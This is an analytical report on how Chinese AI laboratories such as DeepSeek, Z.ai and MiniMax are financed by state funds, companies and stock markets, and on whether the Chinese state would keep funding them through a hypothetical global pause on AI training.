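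The money often passes through two layers of funds. A parent fund invests in several smaller funds, which raise more from outside investors and then buy shares in companies. Professional managers run the smaller funds, but many of these managers work for the state. State-owned managers ran about 70% of the money in China's venture-capital and private-equity market at the end of 2025, according to Kwan's *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*.

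Each fund's founding plan names the industries it will invest in. Trial rules on where government funds may invest, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), require those industries to fit national plans and the "encouraged" category of official industry lists. Local governments usually also require managers to invest some multiple of the public contribution locally. If a city puts in 1 billion yuan and asks for 1.5 times that, half of a 3-billion-yuan fund must go to local companies, even if better ones are elsewhere. Some investments need approval from several government agencies after the fund's own committee has agreed. Officials may also blame managers for losing public money, and Kwan finds that state-owned managers therefore prefer safer, more mature companies. A laboratory that had stopped improving its product would be an awkward investment for them.

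Guidance funds usually last 10 to 20 years. They get their money back by selling their shares in a company, ideally after it lists on a stock exchange, or by using a redemption clause to make the company buy the shares back. Private investors are often repaid before the government. Suppose the 2 billion yuan in the example comes from private investors who have been promised their money back plus 0.3 billion, and the fund's shares sell for 2.5 billion. The private investors receive 2.3 billion and the city receives 0.2 billion. The fund overall has lost a sixth of its money, but the city has lost four-fifths of its contribution.

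### Three national funds

Three large national funds matter most for AI.

| Fund | Size (billion yuan) | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase (2024) | 344 | Chips and chipmaking equipment | 15 years |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 | Early-stage AI companies | Not established |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 from the central government | Early-stage companies in many technologies | 20 years |

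The government created the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 to build up the chip industry. Its third phase has 19 shareholders, including the finance ministry and the largest state banks, according to TrendForce. *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立,拓展新产业空间* (田, 2025) lists only two contributors to the AI fund, the Big Fund's third phase and a Shanghai fund manager. Adding the AI fund's 60 billion to the third phase's 344 billion therefore counts much of the same money twice.

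Without the double counting, the three funds have roughly 450 billion yuan, or about $65 billion, to invest over a decade or more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to eleven times as much in 2026 alone.

Even the 450 billion is mostly money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Investors in this kind of fund pay in stages. The six state banks that committed 114 billion yuan to the Big Fund's third phase in 2024 expected to pay it over ten years. Kwan writes that the Big Fund has invested about 700 billion yuan over its three phases. That nearly equals the phases' combined registered capital of 687 billion, so it is probably the amount shareholders promised rather than the amount chipmakers have received.

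The gap is wider for the national venture capital guidance fund. *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) reported a size of up to 1 trillion yuan, but only a tenth of that is central government money. The organisers hope to raise the rest from local governments, state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each of the national fund's three regional funds at more than 50 billion yuan, but their registered capital is only about 30 to 47 billion each. The national fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its holdings, according to an account of the official briefing on the trading platform Webull.

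Guidance funds in general have often raised less than their targets. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025) gives a combined target of 12.19 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, but only about 4.5 trillion under management in mid-2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same funds, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Wei's academic study, *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, also finds that the funds raised much less than their targets. Some of the money they do raise never reaches a company, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

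### How state money replaced foreign money

Foreign investors paid for much of China's first generation of internet companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture-capital deals in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. As relations with the United States worsened, many foreign firms withdrew or split off their Chinese businesses before the US investment restrictions took effect in January 2025. Wang also reports that the share of China's venture capital raised by dollar funds fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

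Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap. Financial rules introduced in 2018 cut off the investment products that had supplied most of their money. In 2021 the government cracked down on large internet companies, and disputes over auditing made it harder for start-ups to list in New York. By 2024 venture-capital fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and 82% of the new money going into funds was state-owned.

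That 82% is so high partly because private investment had fallen. If the state invests 80 billion yuan a year while private investment falls from 80 billion to 20 billion, the state's share rises from 50% to 80% without the state spending any more. The share also depends on what is measured. Ji Xing, a partner at Lighthouse Capital, told KrASIA in *Beneath the bureaucracy* that state-backed investors supplied 41% of the money in yuan funds in 2023, up from 20% in 2014.

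AI shows the same trend. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to data from the company PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Each deal counts in full, even if the state investor contributes very little. All Chinese AI deals totaled $10–11 billion a year from 2024, less than half the 2021 peak.

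State money may influence private investors. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that 71% of the AI companies that received both government and private venture capital got the government money first. Private investors may have treated it as a sign of official approval. In a pause, they might look for the same sign before investing more.

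### DeepSeek before and after 2026

DeepSeek grew without outside shareholders. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until June 2026, according to CIW News' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. In early 2025 he turned investors away. He was especially wary of those with state links because he thought ties to Beijing would make it harder to spread DeepSeek's models abroad, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Interfax-Ukraine's *DeepSeek може випустити нову ШІ-модель у квітні, засновник не хоче продавати акції*.

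When DeepSeek did look for outside money, the first reports exaggerated the state's part. In May 2026 Lazarus described the Big Fund as the lead investor. When the round closed in June, the largest investor was Liang, with about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed about 2% by either of two reports. The Information put its share at 1 billion yuan, according to HK01's summary, *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*, and the Wall Street Journal put it at about $150 million out of more than $6.7 billion, according to UDN's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*.

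State-owned investors supplied a much larger share in November, when DeepSeek raised a reported 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). Their share was 27%, according to The Information's breakdown in World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. That would be about 28.5 billion yuan. Across both rounds, technology companies supplied 41.9%, venture-capital and private-equity firms 26.5%, state-owned investors 18.8% and Liang 12.8%.

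DeepSeek has not published these figures, but company registration records support part of them. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the state-owned phone company China Mobile and an arm of the state-owned broker Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the November money. Together, these are more than half of the reported 27%. The rest would come from investors such as China Telecom and China Life, whose individual contributions the press has not reported. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* gives the state's share only as "more than a fifth".

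The state's share also depends on which investors count as part of the state. The chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, which both have large state shareholders, reportedly invested undisclosed amounts in November. If the breakdown classes them as technology companies, 27% is too low under a broad definition of the state. Under a narrow definition, 27% is too high because it includes China Mobile, which earns its money from phone customers and does not need government funding to invest. Citic Securities also has a commercial motive, since DeepSeek has reportedly hired it to prepare a stock-market listing.

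### Why DeepSeek's terms may matter more than its shareholders

The investors who joined in June accepted stricter terms than usual. They had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. People close to Liang said he wanted to screen out investors looking for quick cash, HK01 reports. The November investors also entered through a partnership he controls. He still held about 67% of the company after that round, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*.

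Preventing investors from selling avoids a rush of sales that would lower the price at which DeepSeek could raise more money and the value of any shares it gives its staff, though it does not in itself keep cash in the company. The investors' lack of votes probably matters more, because in a long pause ordinary investors might press a laboratory to sack researchers, sell itself or return its remaining money. DeepSeek's investors cannot outvote Liang, who has told them that he puts research ahead of short-term revenue, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

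DeepSeek's spending is not public, so any estimate of how long its money would last is only illustrative. If it had all 156.5 billion yuan in the bank and lost 30 billion a year, the money would last 5.2 years. Without the 29.5 billion from state-owned investors, it would last 4.2 years, or one year less. Liang controls the company, so he would decide whether it spent those four years on research.

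The national AI fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek, is exempt from both restrictions, so it can vote its shares and sell them when it likes. CIW News treats this as giving Beijing a unique position, but the fund's 1 billion yuan bought only about 0.25% of a company then worth about 400 billion. The fund could not outvote Liang, so any influence it has comes from the government behind it.

Liang's terms may also make DeepSeek harder to rescue. Some state investors stayed out of the November round because they would not accept the partnership structure, according to World Journal. If DeepSeek ran short of money in a pause, they might invest only in return for voting rights. Liang has so far been able to refuse such terms. In July, partly out of frustration at leaked remarks, he suspended a fundraising round that sought at least 10 billion yuan, and four months later DeepSeek raised ten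 times that amount.

Money also does not guarantee that a laboratory keeps its researchers. CIW News argues that DeepSeek raised money mainly because rivals were poaching its staff. Luo Fuli, who had worked on its V3 model, went to Xiaomi, and Guo Daya went to ByteDance. A formal valuation lets DeepSeek offer employees shares with a known price. Fan and Li instead emphasise the company's plans to expand computing capacity. A pause would reduce the need for training chips, but rich Chinese companies could still hire DeepSeek's researchers.

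### Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun

Local governments have backed Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, more openly than DeepSeek. In December 2024, Z.ai raised 3 billion yuan from investors including the state-backed Zhongguancun Science City in Beijing. Three months later, it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including two from Hangzhou, one of them a city industrial fund, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, citing Reuters. Z.ai said it would use the Hangzhou money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding region, much as guidance funds usually require.

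Since then Z.ai has relied on the stock market. Its Hong Kong prospectus showed revenue of 191 million yuan and a loss of 2.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Excluding share-based pay and changes in the accounting value of investors' shares, the loss was about 1.75 billion. Z.ai had about 2.6 billion yuan in cash and raised roughly 3.9 billion more when it listed in January 2026. Together, these sums would have covered less than two years of losses at that rate. The analyst Dan Ives said Z.ai raised another $5 billion in September 2026, which would cover more than nine additional years at the same rate, or about three if losses have tripled.

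MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to its prospectus. Most of this was an accounting loss of the kind that inflated Anthropic's figures, and the adjusted loss was $186 million. MiniMax had about $1 billion in cash and short-term investments and raised another $620 million in its January 2026 listing. At the adjusted rate of loss, this money would have lasted more than six years. Its largest outside shareholder before the listing was Alibaba, not a government fund.

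These runways are out of date, since both companies have probably increased their spending, but they suggest that a laboratory with small commitments can last a long time without state funding. In June 2026 the stock market valued Z.ai at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion, according to Jiang, so Z.ai would be better able to sell new shares during a pause.

Less is known about the finances of Moonshot and StepFun. Moonshot raised $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion, which had risen to $30 billion by June. Lazarus includes it among companies funded by "government entities and state-backed corporations", but this description is too broad because Alibaba has been one of Moonshot's largest backers. The description fits StepFun better, since it raised about $717 million in January from a group that included Shanghai state investment funds and the private-equity arm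 of China Life. Without accounts showing the two companies' cash and losses, any estimate of how long either could survive a pause would be a guess.

### Companies that pay for AI from their own profits

Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, can keep their AI teams without money from a guidance fund. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about 127 billion yuan a year, more than five times what the Big Fund's third phase could invest annually if it spread its capital evenly over 15 years. ByteDance reportedly planned 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, slightly more than DeepSeek raised in its two rounds.

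Tencent made a profit of 194 billion yuan in 2024 and spent 77 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets. It could also afford to put 20 billion into DeepSeek in 2026, about two-thirds as much as all the state-owned investors combined. Alibaba has less money to spare. In the three months to September 2025, it spent about 22 billion yuan more cash than its businesses brought in. Like the American hyperscalers, it could improve its cash flow during a pause by building less.

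The table sets out who finances each laboratory. "Not established" marks gaps in the evidence and does not mean zero.

| Laboratory | State-owned investors | Companies and founders | Investment funds and stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (2026 rounds) | 18.8% | 54.7%, including 12.8% from Liang | 26.5% |
| Z.ai | Beijing and Hangzhou funds; share not established | Alibaba and Tencent among early backers; share not established | Hong Kong listing; about $5 billion in September 2026 |
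| MiniMax | Not established | Alibaba the largest outside shareholder before listing | $620 million from listing |
| Moonshot | Not established | Alibaba a large backer; current share not established | Venture capital; share not established |
| StepFun | Shanghai funds and China Life; share not established | Tencent among backers; share not established | Venture capital; share not established |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Little direct funding known; total not established | Mainly their own profits | Shares and bonds when needed |

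### Loans, vouchers, power and purchases

Governments can help a laboratory without buying its shares. State banks can offer it cheap loans, as Bank of China did for DeepSeek in early 2025. A company that borrows 10 billion yuan at 2% instead of 5% saves 300 million yuan a year. But it still has to repay the 10 billion, so loans are a poor way to survive a long period without growth.

Many cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them. A voucher covering 30% of the cost would save a start-up 3 million yuan on a 10 million yuan bill, which is useful for a small company but trivial beside ByteDance's budget. A training pause would automatically reduce the subsidy, because companies that rent fewer chips have smaller bills for the city to share.

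Cheap electricity mainly helps data-centre operators, and AI laboratories gain only if the operators pass on the saving. In 2025 some local governments, including those of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, began cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The discount offsets the extra electricity those chips use, so it supports Chinese chipmakers as much as laboratories.

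Purchases by government bodies and state-owned companies could be more valuable in a pause, since they bring in revenue when investors are cautious. But the state can also use a company's models without paying for them. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, many local governments installed its models on their own systems. The models were free to download, so DeepSeek might have earned nothing from an installation unless the customer also paid for its services. There is no reliable estimate of what all four kinds of support are worth to the leading laboratories, but together they could make the state's contribution larger than its share of the laboratories' equity.

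### Paying and steering

"State-directed" describes China's chip industry well. The Big Fund has backed companies along the whole supply chain, including the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, and its shareholders are largely state bodies and state banks. PitchBook's Kaidi Gao told Lazarus that the state cannot match Nvidia and the other AI giants directly, so it puts money where it can be used most readily, such as chips, computing infrastructure and hardware. Funding for data centres is more mixed. State-owned phone companies build them and local governments subsidise their power, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also pay for large amounts of capacity.

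The term is less accurate as a description of how the laboratories are funded. Private companies, founders and investors supplied about four-fifths of DeepSeek's new equity. The largest technology companies pay for AI mainly from profits, and Z.ai and MiniMax can sell shares in Hong Kong. StepFun may be closer to the popular picture of a state-funded laboratory, but confirming that would require its full accounts.

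The government steers the AI labs more than it pays for them. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without permission, according to Lazarus. The instruction cost the state nothing, but it restricted a source of funds that the companies might want in a pause. Closing off foreign capital would make them more dependent on Chinese companies, Hong Kong shareholders and the state.

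This weakens the claim that state funds already keep Chinese laboratories staffed and equipped. The 29.5 billion yuan that state-owned investors put into DeepSeek is less than a tenth of the Big Fund's third phase, so the state could afford to support a few laboratories in an emergency if it made them a priority. But local governments provide about 80% of China's industrial support, and much of it goes to whole sectors instead of chosen companies, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. To keep particular laboratories operating through a long pause, the state would have to support them more deliberately than it does now.

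## Would the Chinese state keep paying during a pause?

During a long pause, Chinese officials would be paying laboratories that had stopped the work the money was meant for. The central government could probably fund a few favoured laboratories for years. Cities and provinces, which supply most of China's industrial support, look much less dependable. Under national policy they are supposed to be patient, but their investment contracts and falling income from land put them under pressure not to wait.

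### The case for patience

The best evidence that the state would keep paying is the January 2025 guidance on government investment funds from the General Office of the State Council. The Office asks the funds to act as "long-term and patient capital" and to play a "counter-cyclical" role by investing when others are pulling out. It adds that "normal investment risks shall be tolerated" and that officials should not judge a fund only by one project or one year.

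Suppose a fund puts 100 million yuan into each of ten companies, loses everything on seven and triples its money on the other three. It ends with 900 million yuan, a loss of 10%. If officials judged each investment separately, the manager would have seven failures to explain, but under the guidance they should consider the overall loss and what the fund did for the industry. According to China Daily (2025), the lack of such protection had held fund managers back. A manager with a stake in a paused laboratory would have a fairly good defence, since a government decision, not mismanagement, would have stopped the laboratory's work.

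How long a fund can wait for returns also depends on who supplies its money. *The Impact of Patient Capital* (Li, Liu and Xu, 2026), a preliminary working paper, studied a 2014 reform that let Chinese insurers invest in yuan venture funds. It compared these funds with dollar funds run by the same managers, which the reform did not affect. After insurers began investing, the yuan funds invested in younger companies and held their shares for longer. The State Council wants more insurance and social-security money in government funds, and if that happens, it may be easier for those funds to wait for returns.

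Chinese state banks can give struggling borrowers many more years to repay when officials want them to. At the end of 2022, a city-owned road builder in Zunyi, in the poor province of Guizhou, could not repay about 15.6 billion yuan of loans. Its banks gave it 20 more years, with no principal due in the first ten. The same treatment would keep an indebted AI laboratory alive. But the laboratories have raised most of their money by selling shares, so the banks have few loans to renew. Making new loans would be a harder decision, because the laboratories have little property to offer as security.

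AI is also prominent in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in six fields, which include chips and basic software but not AI models. Elsewhere in the proposals, the party called for advances in AI's theory and core technology, and it gave a great deal of attention to "AI+", the use of AI throughout the economy. Officials could therefore follow the plan faithfully while giving little money to a laboratory that mainly wanted to train a larger model.

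### How a missed listing reaches the founder

Most Chinese venture investors can use a redemption clause to demand their money back, with interest, from a company, its founder or both if the company disappoints them. The law firm Han Kun (2026) analysed the roughly 250 deals it had worked on in 2025, about 40% of them in AI software or hardware such as robots. Redemption clauses appeared in 87% of the deals in which investors bought shares directly in a mainland company. Of all the deals with such a clause, 83% let investors use it if the company failed to go public by a deadline, and the average simple interest rate was about 8% a year.

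Suppose a city fund invested 200 million yuan in a model developer in 2022, and the founder promised a listing within five years. A pause begins and the company misses the deadline. In 2027 the fund can demand a buyback of its shares for 280 million yuan, which is its investment plus five years' interest at 8%. If the company has 150 million in the bank, it would still owe 130 million after paying the fund everything it has. The fund can then pursue the founder, whose shares may be worth a billion yuan on paper but are almost impossible to sell during a pause. The company alone was responsible for the buyback in only about a tenth of Han Kun's mainland deals.

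Luxin Capital, an investment company controlled by Shandong province, sued Peng Hongyue, the controlling shareholder of Shandong Inlarin Technology, because Inlarin did not list and Peng did not buy back Luxin's stake. A local court froze Peng's property, according to *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights*, a Reuters analysis from November 2024. Some claims have continued after the founder's death. The film company Xiaoma Benteng missed its listing deadline in 2013, and its founder, Li Ming, died suddenly. An investor linked to China Construction Bank then pursued his widow, who became liable for the buyback, according to Caixin Global's *Lack of IPO Opportunities Intensifies Distortion in Equity Investment* (2024).

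A pause might trigger some redemption clauses even before a deadline passes. Another common trigger, according to Han Kun, is a change in Chinese regulation that makes the company's business illegal. A ban on training would probably fall short of that, because the laboratory could still sell its existing models, though a nervous investor might argue otherwise. In about a third of the deals with redemption rights, one investor's demand also allows the others to make theirs, so a single fund could set off claims for far more than its own stake.

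These clauses normally lapse when a company lists, so they are unlikely to threaten Z.ai or MiniMax, which have both listed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun are still private. Liang's control of DeepSeek would make it hard for investors to impose such terms on him, but a founder with less control may have had to accept them.

### Do state investors use these clauses?

State investors often pursue buyback disputes. Shenzhen Capital Group, a venture investor that the Shenzhen government set up, published 41 tender notices in the year to September 2024, and 35 of them concerned such disputes, according to Caixin Global (2024). The same article reports that the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners studied several hundred court decisions. Courts sided with investors in more than 82% of the cases, but investors recovered the full amount in only 4.62% of those.

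The study covers both private and state investors. It understates how often the clauses work because it leaves out companies that paid without being sued. Still, it is odd that investors sue so readily when they recover so little. Managers of state funds probably sue because they could be accused of losing public assets if they let a claim lapse, and suing shows that they followed procedure even if they recover nothing.

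Court practice adds to the pressure because an investor whose contract sets no time limit must demand a buyback within six months of a missed target or lose the right, according to Chen and Gao (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*. A manager who would rather wait therefore has to decide quickly. More than 90% of redemption cases name the founder as well as the company, and many founders then face frozen assets, travel restrictions and a place on the national credit blacklist (Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025*). Founders in that position would probably struggle to hold a research team together.

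Officials also have a newer reason to be careful. In April 2026 the General Office of the State Council's *Deepening the Reform of the Investment Approval System* (2026) introduced lifelong responsibility for decisions on government-invested projects. The rules are mainly for projects like roads and public buildings, and may not cover a fund's purchase of shares. Even so, officials may reasonably give them more weight than the document about tolerating losses.

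Investors show signs of becoming less strict about redemption. Redemption clauses appeared in 80% of Han Kun's deals in 2025, the lowest share in nine years. Caixin Global (2026) reports that companies are triggering the clauses far more often because listings have become harder, but that industry guidance now favours more flexible exits. However, Wang finds that guidance funds with nominal lives of 15 to 20 years usually work to much shorter horizons.

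### Regulators have narrowed the exit

A state fund that does not want to sue can wait for the company to list and then sell its shares. This became much harder in the autumn of 2026. The securities regulator told investment banks to pause new listings until the market recovered, and it suspended large share sales by existing shareholders, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Straits Times' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs*. It did this through "window guidance", informal instructions that regulators give in meetings. The CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies had just fallen 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than a decade.

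AI and chip companies were a particular target. The regulator told banks to slow their listings, and the memory-chip maker YMTC put a planned 33-billion-yuan share sale on hold, according to Reuters' *Chipmaker YMTC's IPO on hold as China tightens share sale approvals*. From July to early November the mainland exchanges accepted six new applications, compared with 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). Companies usually rush to apply in June, before their accounts go out of date, so the comparison exaggerates the change. But policy had plainly turned since June, when the regulator's chairman promised to open a special listing route to developers of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

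Chinese AI companies can still list in Hong Kong, but it has become harder. By November the mainland regulator had approved only six Hong Kong listings in 2026 by "red-chip" companies, which are registered abroad but operate in China, compared with 50 in 2025. Nearly 600 companies of all kinds were waiting to list there, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*. Moonshot and DeepSeek both hope to list early in 2027. Z.ai and MiniMax have already listed, but by late November Z.ai's shares had fallen more than 85% from their June peak and MiniMax's had dropped below their issue price (The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026)).

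In a pause, listing limits imposed by one part of the government would trigger redemption claims held by another. Regulators would hold back listings to protect share prices, laboratories would miss their listing deadlines, and state funds would then have six months to decide whether to enforce the claims against the founders. Earlier freezes on mainland listings lasted about 14 months from late 2012 and about four months in 2015, so the current limits may end before any pause begins. But a pause that frightened investors could easily lead to new ones.

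Government purchases might not solve the problem. When regulators slowed the listings of humanoid-robot makers in September, one of their worries was that revenue from state-backed projects might not reflect real demand, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). Regulators could raise the same objection if a laboratory that had relied on government contracts during a pause tried to list.

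The state spends heavily to support share prices. In July 2026, two state investment companies disclosed about $9 billion of share purchases after a sell-off in AI stocks, according to Dragonometry's *Both sides reach for the panic button on AI*. Such purchases would help a laboratory only when it sold new shares.

### Falling land income

Chinese local governments own the urban land in their areas and have long funded much of their spending by selling developers the right to use it. That income has been shrinking since the property market turned down in 2021. In the first ten months of 2026 it was 1,852.6 billion yuan, 25.8% less than a year earlier, according to finance ministry figures reported in *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (Chen, 2026). The drop of about 644 billion yuan is nearly 22 times what state-owned investors put into DeepSeek in 2026.

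Income from residential land in 300 cities was 89% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Caijing's *300城宅地出让金大增近9成！10月土地市场有何信号？* (2026). The rise followed a burst of new plots that cities had put on the market in September. Developers were no keener to buy, paying on average only 1.5% above the asking price, the smallest premium in years. In October the cities offered 46% less land than a year before.

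The ordinary budget is in better shape. Its revenue rose 4.9% in the ten months, and its spending rose 1%. Spending on science and technology rose 0.5%, while health spending rose 7.8%, so there is no sign in this budget that officials were protecting research at the expense of other spending.

Part of the ordinary budget's strength comes from the AI boom. Dragonometry points to the tax on share trading, which has risen along with AI and chip stocks and brought in 251.1 billion yuan in the ten months, up 54.1%. The tax supplied only about 1.3% of total revenue but roughly a tenth of its growth. If a pause ended the enthusiasm for AI shares, the tax would stop growing, though the central government, which receives it, could absorb the loss.

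Local governments can still borrow. In the same ten months they issued 4.58 trillion yuan of new bonds and 4.89 trillion to refinance old debts, which left them owing 61 trillion, according to Qatar Day's *China Issues $687 Billion in New Local Government Bonds in 10 Months* (2026). A city that borrows more to refinance old debts than to raise new money will want a strong reason to support a company with nothing new to sell. The 2025 guidance also forbids local governments from borrowing secretly for their funds or forcing banks and state-owned companies to contribute.

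Beijing could still pay for a handful of laboratories despite all this. The national funds get their money from the central budget and the largest state banks, which do not depend on land sales. Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou, home to most of the leading laboratories, are also much richer than the average Chinese city. Falling land income is a bigger threat to the hundreds of smaller AI companies that rely on poorer places, and the state already lets many of those companies fail. Wang cites a figure of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years.

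### Three chip companies

China's record with chipmakers shows that the state can wait years for a company to succeed, but can also stop its support suddenly. SMIC, now the country's largest contract chipmaker, lost money every year from 2005 to 2009. State-owned investors still bought stakes: the telecoms company Datang in 2008, China's sovereign wealth fund in 2011 and the Big Fund in 2015. By 2024 SMIC's sales were about $8 billion a year.

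SMIC is the most encouraging precedent for a paused laboratory, but its backers could see a working factory getting better. In each of its loss-making years, SMIC sold more than $1 billion of chips, and its engineers kept improving their methods. A laboratory under a training ban would be selling the same models every year to customers who could download rival models for free.

Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory. It hired a former research chief of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, as its chief executive, and a district government in Wuhan supported it with land and money. Its majority owner had put in no money of its own. In mid-2020 the district admitted that the project was badly short of funds. The district took over the company that November and, a few months later, told the remaining staff to leave. Hongxin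 never made chips for sale.

Tsinghua Unigroup was a much larger failure. Tsinghua University controlled 51% of it through a holding company, and many lenders assumed that the state would back its debts. Unigroup had borrowed heavily to buy chip businesses. It defaulted on a 1.3-billion-yuan bond in November 2020 and entered a court-supervised bankruptcy in 2021. The following year a state-backed group of investors took it over for 60 billion yuan, and creditors received a mix of cash, shares and delayed repayment. YMTC, which began as a Unigroup subsidiary, survived with money from other state shareholders and is the company whose listing regulators have just held up.

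Officials let Unigroup's owners and lenders lose money but kept its useful factories running. Something similar would probably happen to an American neocloud in bankruptcy. The precedent is less reassuring for a laboratory, whose most valuable asset is its researchers. A new owner can buy a factory from a bankruptcy court and reopen it, but researchers who left during the proceedings may already have taken other jobs.

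### Computing centres that stay open

Local governments have also kept AI computing centres open without getting much research out of them. After ChatGPT's success, they backed hundreds of these centres, many in western provinces with cheap power but few AI companies. In July 2025 Reuters reported that such centres were running at 20–30% of capacity. That figure came from people in the industry, not an audit, but Chinese media had reported similar idle capacity earlier that year.

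A data centre that uses only 2,500 of its 10,000 chips still counts as 10,000 chips in a province's statistics. Idle chips that are slow, or scattered among small sites with poor connections, may be useless for training a large model even when a laboratory wants them.

Keeping such a centre open is fairly easy for officials because the building is already there, local people work in it, and closing it would mean admitting a mistake. A research team has none of these advantages. It needs high salaries and a steady supply of interesting work, and a provincial official may not notice for some time that its best members have gone. The number of data centres that survive a pause would therefore be a poor measure of whether China had preserved its ability to train frontier models.

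### What would officials want from a laboratory that cannot train?

The simplest choice would be to pay the laboratory to wait. Salaries cost far less than training. A laboratory with 1,000 staff, each costing 2 million yuan a year, would need 10 billion yuan for a five-year pause, about a third of what state-owned investors put into DeepSeek in 2026. The researchers could work on safety or prepare for training to resume. But fund managers would have to justify the expense to auditors every year with little to show for it, and it would look wasteful if nobody knew when the pause would end.

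Officials also want AI companies to work on applications and chips, so they could move the laboratory's staff to those areas. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Existing models could do much of that work. The engineers could also rewrite software to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, which would directly serve the drive for self-reliance. Most officials would probably prefer to reassign staff in this way, because it would give them results to report. The laboratory would stay in business, but after several years its staff might be better at building applications such as hospital software than at training frontier models.

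Merging laboratories would save money on computing and management. The government has done this with state-owned companies. In 2015 it merged the two main train makers, partly because they had been undercutting each other abroad. Merging laboratories would be harder because they have private owners and strong-willed founders. Liang could block a merger involving DeepSeek, and Alibaba and ByteDance don't need one. StepFun and other laboratories with large state investors are more likely candidates. A merger would also give researchers an obvious moment to leave.

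Officials would probably combine these approaches by keeping a small protected group on long-term research and moving most of the staff to products. How well that preserved a laboratory would depend on whether its best people were in the protected group.

### When the government turns against an industry

The state could also decide that it no longer wanted some of these companies to prosper. In November 2020 regulators stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. In July 2021 they began a security investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi days after it listed in New York, and the company later had to delist.

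Private tutoring companies fared worse. That same month the government banned them from teaching school subjects for profit. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021, according to its founder. The companies' commercial success did not protect them once the government had concluded that they were harming families.

A training pause would presumably begin because governments saw advanced AI as dangerous. Beijing might then support its laboratories as national assets while restricting them as a threat. The crackdown suggests that it could impose restrictions quickly and later reverse them. By February 2025, Xi was meeting Alibaba founder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang at a gathering meant to reassure private companies. Investors who sold in 2021 could not have known when the reversal would come.

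### How to tell whether the state is being patient

If a pause began, outsiders could look for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Sign of patience | Sign of impatience |
|---|---|---|
| Fund payments | State funds pay in what they have promised and buy new shares in paused laboratories | Promised money stays unpaid, or goes only to chips and applications |
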